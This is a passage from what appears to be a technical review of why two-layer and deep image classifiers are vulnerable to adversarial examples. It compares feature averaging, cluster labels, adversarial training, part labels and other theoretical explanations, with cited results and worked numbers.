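The theory of clusters does not explain this gain. In the even-or-odd task, the neurons did not learn the individual digits. In the ten-digit task, the labels already separate the digits, so there are no obvious hidden clusters to average. Most of the improvement also comes from raising p from 1 to 2, even though for orthogonal centres p = 2 gives a neuron no preference for the nearest centre.

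Min and Vidal suggest that pReLU networks are more robust because their hidden layers keep more of the differences between images of the same class. They collected the hidden layer's responses to all the training images in a matrix and measured the matrix's stable rank, roughly the number of directions in which the responses vary substantially. It was much larger for pReLU than for ReLU. They found only a correlation and left the question of cause to future work.

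### Tests on features from a pretrained network

A second experiment used data closer to what the theory assumes. Min and Vidal took ResNet152, a deep image classifier trained on ImageNet, removed its final layer and used the remaining network to turn photographs from Caltech256 into lists of features. The features of each class form a cluster. They grouped the 256 classes into ten larger classes, whose members had no common meaning, and trained pReLU networks with 2,000 neurons to predict the larger class. As p increased, the networks became both more accurate and more robust.

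This supports using pReLU as the last stage of a larger system whose earlier layers have already separated the data into clusters. But those earlier layers are an ordinary ReLU network, and a small change to a photograph may cause a large change in its features, which a robust last stage cannot make up for.

In a related paper, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) look for robustness guarantees based on the approximate Gaussian clusters in pretrained networks' internal features.

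### Other networks with high powers

Krotov and Hopfield (2017) connected high powers with robustness before Min and Vidal did. In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, they trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and varied a power n, where n = 2 corresponds to ReLU. When n was 2 or 3, each hidden neuron responded to a feature that several digits share, whereas when n was 20 or 30, most neurons specialised in a prototype of one digit. The error rate on unaltered images stayed between 1.4% and 1.8%.

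Krotov and Hopfield also changed images until they lay on the boundary between two classes. For n = 2 or 3, the altered image looked like the original with some speckled noise. For n = 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, which a person might also find ambiguous. The n = 30 network correctly classified 97% of the adversarial images made to fool the n = 2 and n = 3 networks. This is a fairly weak test of robustness because those attacks did not target the n = 30 network.

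*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), a review of this kind of model, warns against concluding that high powers make every network robust. The plain polynomial ReLU, for example, fails on Gaussian clusters.

For deep networks, the closest evidence comes from work on interpretability. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced a similar penalty on the angle between inputs and weights, whose strength is set by B, to make the decisions of deep image classifiers easier to explain. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) explains that a larger B reduces the output of badly aligned weights in every layer, which increases the pressure during training to align weights with inputs.

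*B-cos LM* (2025) measured this effect in versions of the language model BERT. Larger values of B generally aligned weights more closely with their inputs, but at B = 2.5 some weights aligned very poorly, particularly in later layers. So the penalty influences what deep networks learn roughly as the two-layer theory suggests, but close alignment does not guarantee robustness.

The attacks that Min and Vidal describe all follow the network's gradient. Tests that use only such attacks can overestimate robustness if an activation function makes the gradient uninformative, and many earlier defences failed once attackers adapted to them. The critical radius of the ideal classifier f_p is proved to hold against every attack, but the image classifiers have no such guarantee, so testing them with attacks that do not use gradients would be a useful check.

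## Do finer labels or adversarial training give a robust network?

A two-layer network with the ordinary ReLU can also become robust if it is trained on labels for each point's cluster instead of only its class. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent then learns one centre per neuron, and that the network withstands perturbations of order √d. Adversarial training, which keeps the two class labels but trains on attacked inputs, moves the neurons in the same direction, though less far. On real images, finer labels usually improve robustness, but the reason is less clear.

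### Training on cluster labels

The network now has k outputs, one for each cluster:

f_j(x) = (1/h) Σ ReLU(w_jr·x),

where the sum runs over the h neurons that belong to output j. It has no biases. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities, p_j = e^(f_j) / Σ e^(f_i), and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p_j for the correct cluster j. To get an answer to the original two-class question, we add up the probabilities of the class +1 clusters and subtract those of the class −1 clusters. The sign of the result is the predicted class.

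Li and colleagues keep the conditions of their averaging theorem, including that d is at least of order k^10, and train for between about k^8/η and exp(√k) steps. With probability close to 1, the weight vector of every neuron of output j is then within o(d^(−1/2)) of λμ_j/‖μ_j‖², where λ is at least of order ln k. The network's two-class answer is almost always right on new points, and it stays right under every perturbation of length up to √d/10. This radius is optimal up to a constant factor, since no accurate classifier can be robust to perturbations longer than about 0.71√d.

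### Why the neurons no longer average

Under binary labels, every cluster in a class pulls equally on that class's neurons. With cluster labels, a point from cluster j pulls on the neurons of output j with strength 1 − p_j, where p_j is the network's predicted probability for cluster j, and a point from any other cluster pushes them away with strength p_j. With ten clusters, every probability starts near 0.1, so a neuron's own cluster pulls with strength about 0.9, and each of the other nine, including the four in the same class, pushes with strength about 0.1. The pushing soon stops because a neuron that has moved away from a cluster is inactive on that cluster's points and receives no gradient from them. After that, only the neuron's own cluster centre keeps growing in its weight vector.

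The rest of the proof follows the binary case, and all k outputs grow at nearly the same rate.

### What the softmax contributes

Decoupled weights without biases were fragile in the two-class network, but the softmax protects them in the k-class network. The sign of the answer depends on which class has the larger sum of e^(f_j), and the exponential gives one large output more weight than several small ones.

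How well this works depends on λ, the size of the correct output at a cluster centre. When λ is small, e^f is close to 1 + f, so comparing sums of exponentials is the same as comparing sums of outputs, and the classifier is fragile, with radius √(d/(k₋ + 1)). When λ is large, the largest output determines the answer, so the classifier picks the nearest centre. The table gives the length of the shortest successful attack at a centre for ten clusters, five in each class, without noise.

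| λ | Length relative to √d | Length for d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.41 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 32.4 |
| 4.6 | 0.69 | 38.4 |
| Very large | 0.71 | 39.2 |

The theorem requires so many steps because the proof needs λ to reach 2 ln k, which is 4.6 for ten clusters, and λ grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. Once λ is that large, a perturbation of length √d/10 leaves the correct output at least ln k above every other output, so the other class cannot match the correct one even if all its clusters contribute.

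The guaranteed radius is again conservative. For d = 3,072 it is 5.5, which exceeds the averaged network's true radius, √(d/k), only when there are more than 100 clusters.

### Labels alone are not enough

A network can fit the cluster labels perfectly and still be fragile. Li and colleagues give an example with one neuron per output. Each neuron's weight vector is its own cluster centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. At a centre of class +1, the correct output is 2d, the other outputs of that class are d, and the outputs of class −1 are zero. The correct output exceeds every other output by at least d, so the loss is practically zero and the network assigns almost every new point to the correct cluster.

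The shared sum makes this network fragile because moving an input against S₊ − S₋ lowers every output of class +1 and raises every output of class −1. For an input at a cluster centre, the shortest attack that changes the class has length 2√(d/(k + 6)), which is 19.4 for d = 10,000 and 100 clusters. The corresponding length is 10 for the averaged binary network and 70.7 for a network that picks the nearest centre.

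Gradient descent from small weights does not reach this fragile network. The network needs positive coefficients for every centre in the class, but in the proof, a centre's coefficient in a neuron's weight vector can be positive only if the centre belongs to that neuron's output.

The margin argument supports the same conclusion. The fragile network and the decoupled one both separate the correct output from the runner-up by d, but with five clusters in each class, the squared length of each weight vector is eight times as large in the fragile network. The implicit bias towards small weights, which does harm in the binary task by favouring averaging, is therefore helpful here because it favours separate centres. The theorem does not cover a network that starts from averaged weights, such as one first trained on two labels and then fine-tuned on k.

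### Do the weights of real classifiers show this?

On the synthetic clusters, neurons trained with two labels average the cluster centres, as before. With ten labels, each neuron has a high cosine similarity with one centre and a low similarity with the rest, as the theorem predicts.

Li and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They made the task binary by merging the first five classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) into one class and the last five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) into another. They took ResNet18, an image classifier already trained on CIFAR-10, and replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network of 30 hidden neurons. As each class's centre, they used the average output of the layer below this network over all images in the class.

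They trained the new part on either two or ten labels and compared its weights with the ten centres. For ten labels, they averaged the weight vectors of each output's three neurons. For two labels, they divided each class's 15 neurons into five groups of three and averaged within each group. The cosines between these averages and the centres showed the same two patterns as on the synthetic data.

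One objection is that the ResNet18 had already learned the ten classes, so its features naturally formed ten clusters. A second test avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP's features for two CIFAR-10 images are much more similar when the images share a class, which roughly matches the cluster structure in the theory. A two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on these features, again showed averaging with two labels and decoupling with ten.

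The CLIP test is weaker evidence of averaging than it appears. The binary network had 500 neurons for each class, in five groups of 100. Even if every neuron pointed at a single randomly chosen centre, the average of 100 such neurons would have nearly equal cosines with all five centres, so the plot for the binary network would look much the same whether or not individual neurons average. This problem is smaller with groups of three neurons, and the synthetic experiment, with only five neurons for each class, gives the clearest evidence of the three experiments.

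### Robustness with two and ten labels

To measure robustness, Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks from scratch with either two or ten labels. The two labels were even and odd digits for MNIST, and two groups of five merged classes for CIFAR-10. They turned the ten-label network into a binary classifier by summing the five outputs for each group and subtracting one sum from the other. Then they attacked both networks using projected gradient descent, with perturbations of various Euclidean lengths.

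The ten-label network had the higher robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the synthetic clusters as the perturbations grew larger. It also did better on both image sets when the attack could change every pixel by a limited amount, a kind of perturbation the theorem does not cover.

The synthetic test probably understates the benefit of cluster labels, because it adds up raw outputs rather than probabilities, as the theorem does, and so removes the softmax's protection. Based on the geometry, adding up raw outputs should raise the critical radius from 17.5 to only 22.6, while adding up probabilities should raise it to nearly 39.

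Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues attacked ordinary ten-label CIFAR-10 networks in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) and found that 80% of the errors still fell in the right broad group, vehicles or animals. An attack designed only to change the fine label therefore makes a ten-label network look much more robust on the binary task than it is, so a fair test has to target the binary answer.

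### Decoupled features or more information?

A label with ten equally likely values carries 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a binary label, so the ten-label network might be more robust simply because it learns more from each image.

This explanation does not work for the Gaussian clusters. The neurons still averaged when the network was trained on fifty times as many points. The cluster labels matter because they change the gradient. They add little information beyond the inputs, which already fall into clearly separate groups.

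A useful control would split each class into five random groups unrelated to the clusters, which would also give ten labels. But each group would contain a fifth of every cluster in the class, so these clusters would all start with the same average pull on a neuron, of 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1. The theory therefore predicts that the neurons would average again. Li and colleagues did not include this control in their image experiments, so both explanations remain possible for ResNet18.

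Other work suggests that finer labels broadly change what image classifiers learn. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) compares training on coarse and fine labels of CIFAR-100, which has 100 fine classes. Fine labels improved accuracy on the coarse task, but the benefit shrank as the number of coarse classes rose from 5 to 20, and was negligible above 15. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 only slightly reduced robustness to changes in the type of image, while merging them into 17 reduced it noticeably more. Neither result concerns adversarial attacks, but they show that going from two labels to ten is a large change that affects more than the directions of the neurons in one layer.

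Some evidence, however, suggests that finer labels don't always improve robustness. Ma and colleagues used adversarial training to train one network on only the coarse labels and separate networks to tell apart the fine classes within each coarse class. Together, these networks were better than a single network trained end to end at withstanding attacks that push an input from one coarse class to another. If finer labels always helped, training a network on only the coarse labels should have made the system less robust to these attacks. But the combined system also contains more networks, and adversarial training may already provide some of the benefit that finer labels provide in ordinary training.

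### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training point with the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise (1/n) Σ max log(1 + e^(−y_i f(x_i + ρ))),

where the maximum is over all perturbations ρ of length at most δ, the training radius. In practice, each step first attacks the current network with projected gradient descent and then updates the weights on the altered points, with their original labels.

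Li and colleagues tried adversarial training on the ten synthetic clusters with binary labels. They used 50 neurons for each class instead of five, because adversarial training needs a wider network to work well, and tested training radii of 20 and 40. The larger radius gave the more robust network. Its neurons moved towards single cluster centres, but less clearly than in the network trained on the ten cluster labels. It was much more robust than the network from ordinary training with binary labels, and slightly less robust than the one trained on cluster labels.

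The neurons move because the averaged network no longer fits the training data once the points are attacked. Both training radii exceed that network's critical radius of 17.5. At a cluster centre, an attack of length 20 lowers its output from 3,072 to about −430, so it gets nearly every attacked training point wrong.

A radius of 40 worked best, even though every classifier must fail on about half of all new points at a radius of 39. The 1,000 training points are farther apart than the cluster centres because each has its own noise. Two training points from different clusters are typically 111 apart, so a network could in principle classify all the training points correctly under attacks of length 40. Part of that robustness would come from memorising noise and would not carry over to new points.

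No theorem yet shows that adversarial training decouples the neurons on this data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a robustness result for a simpler mixture, with one Gaussian for each class. It studies a simplified transformer that reads labelled examples of a new task and then classifies a query without changing its weights. After adversarial training on many such tasks, the transformer's robust error on a new task approaches the lowest possible value, and the gap shrinks like 1/N, where N is the number of examples. Ordinary training does not achieve this, even with unlimited data.

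The fragility in Kumano's setting comes from noise that varies by direction, not from averaging, which requires several clusters in a class. If the class centres are m and −m and the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate classifier has weights Σ^(−1)m, while the most robust one has weights (Σ + τI)^(−1)m, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the attack radius. For example, if m = (1, 0.2) and the noise variances are 1 and 0.01, the most accurate classifier gives the second coordinate 20 times the weight of the first because it has little noise, even though an attacker can reverse it with a step of 0.2. With τ = 1, the most robust classifier gives the second coordinate only 0.4 times the weight of the first. If the noise is the same in every direction, as in the clusters here, the two classifiers point the same way.

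Kumano also proves that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy in this setting, a conflict that the orthogonal clusters do not have.

The main practical drawback of adversarial training is the amount of computation it takes, because every training step includes an attack that itself takes several steps. Kumano proposes doing this computation once, to train a general model that then adapts to new tasks.

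### Labels for the parts of objects

Some richer labels describe the parts of an object instead of its subgroup. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) trained a network to mark which pixels belong to which part, such as a head or a wheel. A very small classifier then identified the object from the resulting map of parts alone. They compared the combined model with ResNet-50, a standard classifier of similar size, and trained both adversarially.

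The table shows results for TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy. The part model is the version that summarises each part by its position and size. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Data | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, part model | Robust accuracy, ResNet-50 | Robust accuracy, part model |
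|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet | 90.6% | 90.8% | 7.7% | 24.1% |
| Cityscapes | 96.7% | 97.1% | 52.5% | 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part | 80.2% | 88.5% | 12.6% | 29.5% |

With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose by less than 2 percentage points, but clean accuracy rose by 2.5 to 15.3 points. These gains may come partly from the model's design, since basing every decision on a map of parts limits what an attacker can exploit.

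A larger test removes most of this difficulty. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled the parts in 100 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and trained a network to label the parts in the remaining images. Their classifier learns from these labels through extra layers, which they remove after training, so it ends up with the same structure as the classifier trained without part labels. They trained both classifiers adversarially. With part labels, robust accuracy rose from 38.1% to 39.1% for changes of up to 4 brightness levels, and from 21.6% to 24.3% for changes of Euclidean length 2. Clean accuracy rose from 67.1% to 67.8%.

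These gains are small, perhaps because the network already had 1,000 class labels and adversarial training. Part labels also differ from the cluster labels in the theorem, which divide a class into kinds of image rather than dividing a single image into parts. The results support the general idea that richer labels help, but the experiments don't test whether they help by preventing averaging.

### Who knows the clusters?

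Finer labels are useful only if they are available. In the Gaussian mixture, a simple clustering method could recover the groups, and so the labels, from the inputs alone, but photographs do not separate as cleanly. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) addresses the related problem of training without labels for the subgroups within a class. Its method is meant to give good accuracy on every subgroup, not resistance to attack.

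The hand-made part labels for ImageNet took 50 people about 8,000 hours and covered only 100,000 of the 1.3 million training images. Using only those labels, without the automatic ones, lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%, below that of the network with no part labels. In a talk on their paper, Li and colleagues suggest that AI models that handle both images and text could now label data on a large scale. They also note that people learn to recognise things from much more detailed information than class labels, and are robust without adversarial training.

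Using more labels should help even if each label still covers several clusters. Suppose that each label covers g clusters, that its neurons average the g cluster centres, as they do in the binary task, and that the network predicts the label with the largest output. The critical radius is then √(d/(2g)). With 100 clusters, this is 0.1√d for two labels, 0.22√d for ten and 0.71√d for 100. Going from two labels to ten would make the network about 2.2 times as robust, but still far from optimal. This is consistent with the digit classifiers in the previous section, where ReLU networks trained on all ten labels still misclassified about 70% of images under attacks of length 1.

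## Do other theoretical models reach the same conclusion?

Other theories also predict that two-layer networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, but they give different causes: random weights, too few neurons, weak features in the data, or directions in which the training data have no component. Some of these causes can act alongside feature averaging, and the theories don't all predict the same attack.

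### Random weights

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that ReLU networks with Gaussian weights are vulnerable even before training if each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost any input x of dimension d, following the gradient finds a perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, that changes the sign of the output. If the input has length √d, the perturbation has length about 1.

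Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example, even when the two-layer network is wide. Their network is f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j ψ(w_j·x), where m is the number of neurons, ψ is the activation function, each a_j is a random sign and each w_j has length about 1. The input x has length √d, where d is its dimension.

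1. The output is about 1 in size. Each neuron contributes a term of size about 1/√m, and the m terms mostly cancel because their signs are random.
2. The gradient of the output with respect to the input also has a length of about 1, for the same reason.
3. The gradient hardly changes within a distance much smaller than √d, so the network is nearly linear there.

A step of constant length along or against the gradient therefore reverses the output's sign. In a wide ReLU network, the output's standard deviation and the gradient's length are both 0.71, so an input of length 55 is typically about 1 away from the decision boundary.

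The third step is harder for ReLU than for a smooth activation function, because the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. The proof by Bubeck and colleagues also places an upper limit on the width. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed this limit by showing that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for the attack to work. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to deep networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step of about the same length fools random convolutional networks, although their proof requires a smooth activation function.

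In all these results, the network causes the vulnerability. Daniely and Schacham contrast this with earlier theorems about inputs spread over a sphere or cube, where every classifier that assigns enough inputs to each class must be vulnerable. The random-weight results hold for any distribution of inputs, including ones for which a robust classifier exists.

The results for random networks don't settle the case of trained ones because, as Vardi and colleagues point out, a property of random networks may disappear during training. In a nearly linear network, the distance to the boundary is roughly the size of the output divided by the length of the gradient, and training changes both. On the Gaussian clusters, training produces an averaged network with a critical radius of 17.5 for d = 3,072 and ten clusters, many times that of a random network. The random-weight argument cannot explain why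 training doesn't reach the radius of 39 that the geometry allows.

Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to length 28 and fooled the networks on most of them with perturbations a few units long. That is close to the 1 predicted for random weights, but also not far below the 8.9 that √(d/k) gives for ten orthogonal clusters in 784 dimensions, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

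### Too few neurons

The law of robustness concerns a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. If this constant is small, a small perturbation cannot change the network's output much at any input.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with random labels. They conjectured that any two-layer network with m neurons that fits these labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m). Fitting the labels takes only about one neuron for every d points, but if the conjecture holds, also keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded would take about one neuron per point.

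Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a more general bound in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. For a model with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about md parameters, which gives √(n/m) again. The theorem requires noisy labels, a training error below the noise level, and weights that are not extremely large. The inputs can come from a high-dimensional Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians.

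The bound holds because a smooth function in high dimensions has almost the same value at most inputs, so it is unlikely to match many random labels. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p). With 50,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions, a bounded Lipschitz constant would require about 150 million parameters.

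Later work extends the law. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker bound, √(n/p), for any distribution of inputs in a bounded region. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the original conjecture for two-layer ReLU networks, up to one logarithmic factor, with no limit on the size of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke showed that three-layer networks need such a limit by constructing a counterexample with enormous weights.

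The law sets only a minimum size for a robust network, so it allows networks of every width to be fragile. A network below that size must be steep somewhere, but a larger one can be steep too. In experiments by Vardi and colleagues, for example, widening the network hardly changed its robustness.

Shmalo's proof also suggests why extra neurons may not help. His bound can use the number of distinct hyperplanes where the network's slope changes instead of the number of neurons. A ReLU neuron changes the slope where it switches on, so neurons that switch on at the same hyperplane count only once. In an exactly averaged network, every neuron switches on at one of two hyperplanes, so the bound is the same with thousands of neurons as with two.

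The law does not explain the fragility on Gaussian clusters, because their labels contain no noise. Ten neurons are enough to classify ten clusters robustly, however many training points there are. Bubeck and Sellke think versions of the law may hold without noise, but say that proving them would require studying both how networks learn and what they can represent. The averaging theorem covers both for one kind of data.

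The Lipschitz constant is also limited because it measures the function's steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from the data. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared gradient, so a large constant does not prove that a typical input has an adversarial example nearby.

With these reservations, they estimate that a robust classifier for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the networks trained robustly for it in 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call the estimate highly speculative, mainly because it depends on a guess about how many dimensions photographs effectively have.

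### Dense mixtures in each neuron

In the Gaussian mixture, each point belongs to one cluster. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study inputs that contain several features at once:

x = Σ z_i M_i + noise,

where the M_i are d perpendicular directions and only about s of the d coefficients z_i are nonzero, with s well below √d. Researchers call this sparse coding and often use it to model images, each of which combines a few patterns from a large stock. The class is the sign of Σ c_i z_i, where the numbers c_i all have similar sizes but may have different signs.

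Allen-Zhu and Li prove that gradient descent from small random weights gives a two-layer ReLU network with almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. This remains true with unlimited training data and with weight decay. Up to scale, and with constant factors set to 1, many of the neurons have a weight vector close to

M_j + (s/d) Σ c_i M_i,

where the sum runs over all the features except j. The random start determines which feature M_j a neuron learns, since a neuron that begins slightly closer than usual to one feature grows fastest in that direction. The sum is what they call a dense mixture, a small amount of every other feature.

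The mixture builds up because its direction is positively correlated with the label. The class y is the sign of Σ c_i z_i, so y times this sum is never negative, and each step of gradient descent adds a little of Σ c_i M_i to the neuron, even if the neuron started exactly at a single feature.

The mixture has little effect on ordinary inputs because only about s of its terms match features present in the input, and these partly cancel. An attacker can shift the input slightly along all d features, choosing the signs so that every term pushes the output in the same direction. The neurons for the roughly s features in the input are all active, and their mixtures add up.

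As a rough illustration, if d = 3,072, s = 18, the constants are 1, and the inputs are scaled to length √d, a perturbation of length about d/s², or 9.5, can fool the network. The best classifier withstands perturbations of length up to about √(d/s), or 13, and a linear classifier only about 1. The theorem proves only that the radii from clean and adversarial training differ by a small power of s, so it gives little information about the size of the gap in ordinary dimensions.

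Adversarial training removes the mixtures. The attacked inputs have unusually large components along the mixture direction, so training on them makes gradient descent shrink the mixtures in the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this changes only a vanishing share of the weights, measured by squared length, and that the network then resists every perturbation within the training radius, even if training used only a one-step attack. In their experiment with the image classifier ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, most weight vectors kept nearly the same direction, while robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%. Clean accuracy was over 80% before adversarial training and over 65% afterwards.

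The mixture direction Σ c_i M_i closely resembles S₊ − S₋, the attack direction for the averaged network. Both are sums over all the features, with each feature's sign set by the class it supports, and gradient descent learns both because they correlate with the label. But the mixture is a much smaller part of the neuron. In the example above, the mixture has length s/√d, or 0.32, compared with 1 for the main feature, so the cosine between the neuron and that feature is 0.95. A neuron that averages five cluster centres has a cosine of only 0.45 with each. Adversarial training therefore has to turn neurons much further on the clusters than on sparse-coded data.

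The biases are a likely reason for this difference. Allen-Zhu and Li gradually make each neuron's bias more negative on a fixed schedule, so that weak signals don't activate the neuron and it responds mainly to inputs that contain its own feature. On the clustered data, the biases stay close to zero and each neuron is active on every cluster in its class.

Allen-Zhu and Li also remark that on some data resembling a Gaussian mixture, ordinary gradient descent directly gives the best possible robust accuracy. This is consistent with the averaging theorem, because averaging does no harm when each class has only one cluster.

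### Weak features in many places

The data can also mix features that an attacker can easily erase with features that resist attack. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, divide an image into patches and give each class one strong feature and one weak feature. A few patches contain the strong feature, such as a cat's ear, and the rest contain the weak one, such as a faint texture. Either feature alone is enough to classify the image.

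The network in this model applies the same neurons to every patch and sums the results. Its activation function is a smoothed ReLU that cubes small inputs. Early in training, a neuron's component along a feature therefore grows at a rate that depends on the cube of the feature's strength, summed over the patches that contain it. In the simulation, one patch has a strong feature of size 2 and 15 patches have a weak feature of size 1. The sum is 8 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak one, so the network learns the weak feature first. The loss then approaches zero, which leaves little gradient for learning the strong feature.

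The attack in the simulation can change each coordinate by up to 1.2, which is enough to replace the weak feature in every patch with another class's weak feature, but not enough to erase the strong feature. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network.

Adversarial training starts the same way, but once the network relies on the weak feature, the attacks cancel that feature and it stops growing. The strong feature survives the attacks and keeps growing until the network relies mainly on it. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero for about 150 epochs and then began to rise.

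Here the fragility requires both the right data and gradient descent. A robust solution exists, as it does on the clusters, but the difference between robust and non-robust features is already present in the data. All the cluster centres are equally strong, and the network becomes fragile by combining them. (Whether real images contain non-robust features is an empirical question.)

Which features count as robust depends on how we measure the attack. In the simulation, the weak features in the 15 patches have a combined Euclidean length of √15, or about 3.9, while the strong feature has a length of 2. If the attack were limited only by its total Euclidean length, the strong feature would be easier to erase. Li and Li write that their results extend to other ways of measuring perturbations, which is plausible if the limit applies to each patch separately. But unlike the averaging theorem,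 the model does not explain why networks are fragile to perturbations with a small total Euclidean length.

### Directions the data never use

If all the training points lie in a subspace, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random starting value, because gradient descent only adds multiples of training points. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show that these unchanged parts make the trained network vulnerable to adversarial examples.

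Their network has no biases, and training changes only the first layer. Suppose the data leave ℓ of the d dimensions unused and an input activates half of the neurons. With standard initial weights, the part of the gradient in the unused directions then has length about √(ℓ/(2d)).

Real images come close to this situation. For CIFAR-10, Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 dimensions contain 95% of the variance. If the other 2,856 were completely unused, the gradient in those directions would have a length of about 0.68. An output of 5 (a logistic loss of 0.007) could then change sign after a step of about 7, if the network stays roughly linear over that distance. The step moves the input away from all the training data, including the other class.

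Melamed and colleagues prove that the same adversarial direction works for every input in the subspace, and that only the perturbation length needed varies. The proof requires many more unused dimensions than neurons. For d = 3,072, it covers networks with at most eight neurons. Their experiments with wider and deeper networks suggest that the effect is more general.

Smaller initial weights reduce this fragility. Reducing their variance from the standard 1/d to 1/(2d²) makes the gradient in the unused directions at most 1/√d, small enough to be compatible with a robust radius of order √d. Weight decay has the same effect because it shrinks the unused weights by a constant factor at every step and nothing in training increases them again. With a step size of 0.1 and a weight-decay strength of 0.0005, for example, it would take about 87,000 steps to shrink them as much as the smaller initialization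 does.

In one experiment, Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST images onto 32 dimensions and trained a three-layer network. Smaller initial weights made the network more robust to attacks in the unused directions and to unrestricted attacks. They barely changed its robustness to attacks within the 32 dimensions, so its vulnerability to those attacks must have another cause.

### Initial weights, weight decay and the optimiser

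Leftover weights cause fragility when the initial weights are large, whereas the averaging theorem applies only when the initial weights are tiny. In the synthetic experiment by Li, Pan and colleagues, the 1,000 training points leave at least 2,072 of the 3,072 dimensions unused, but the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.00001, so the leftover weights are negligible. The neurons still average the cluster centres. Shrinking the initial weights can therefore remove the fragility caused by leftover weights while creating the conditions for averaging.

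Large initial weights don't solve the problem either, because they favour the kernel regime, in which the first layer barely changes. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that on sparse-coded data, a kernel model does no better than guessing under attacks that change each coordinate by a very small amount. The result holds even when the data have no noise and a linear classifier would have perfect clean accuracy. It covers every choice of trained weights, so adversarial training cannot help. Unlike a network that learns features, a kernel model cannot learn to filter out weak signals along particular features.

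Weight decay also helps against only some causes of fragility. It removes leftover weights, but the dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li form despite it, because training keeps rebuilding them from the data. For networks that separate the training data, weight decay leads to nearly the same equations as maximising the margin, so there is no reason to expect it to prevent fragility on the clusters.

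Less is known about other optimisers. In the three-cluster example of Vasudeva and colleagues, Adam separated directions that gradient descent averaged. Adam could also change the leftover weights. It rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its steps can leave the subspace of the data unless that subspace lines up with the coordinate axes. The proof by Melamed and colleagues covers only gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, and it remains open whether Adam's changes to the leftover weights would make a network more or less robust.

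### Where the attacks point

The theories differ on the direction of the attack and on whether the same attack should work on another network trained on the same data from a different random start.

| Theory | Cause of fragility | Direction of the attack | Works on another network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature averaging | Gradient descent, with many clusters per class | S₊ − S₋ | Yes |
| Random weights | Near-linearity of the untrained network | The network's own gradient | No |
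| Law of robustness | Too few parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly | No prediction | No prediction |
| Dense mixtures | Gradient descent on sparse-coded data | Signed sum of all the features | Yes |
| Weak features | Gradient descent on data with many weak features | From one class's weak feature to another's | Yes |
| Unused directions | Initial weights that training never changes | Perpendicular to the data | No |

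In the explanations based on averaging, dense mixtures and weak features, a robust network would fit the training data equally well, but gradient descent learns a direction that correlates with the label across many features or patches. The attack combines many small changes along this direction. Because the data determine the direction, independently trained networks should share it.

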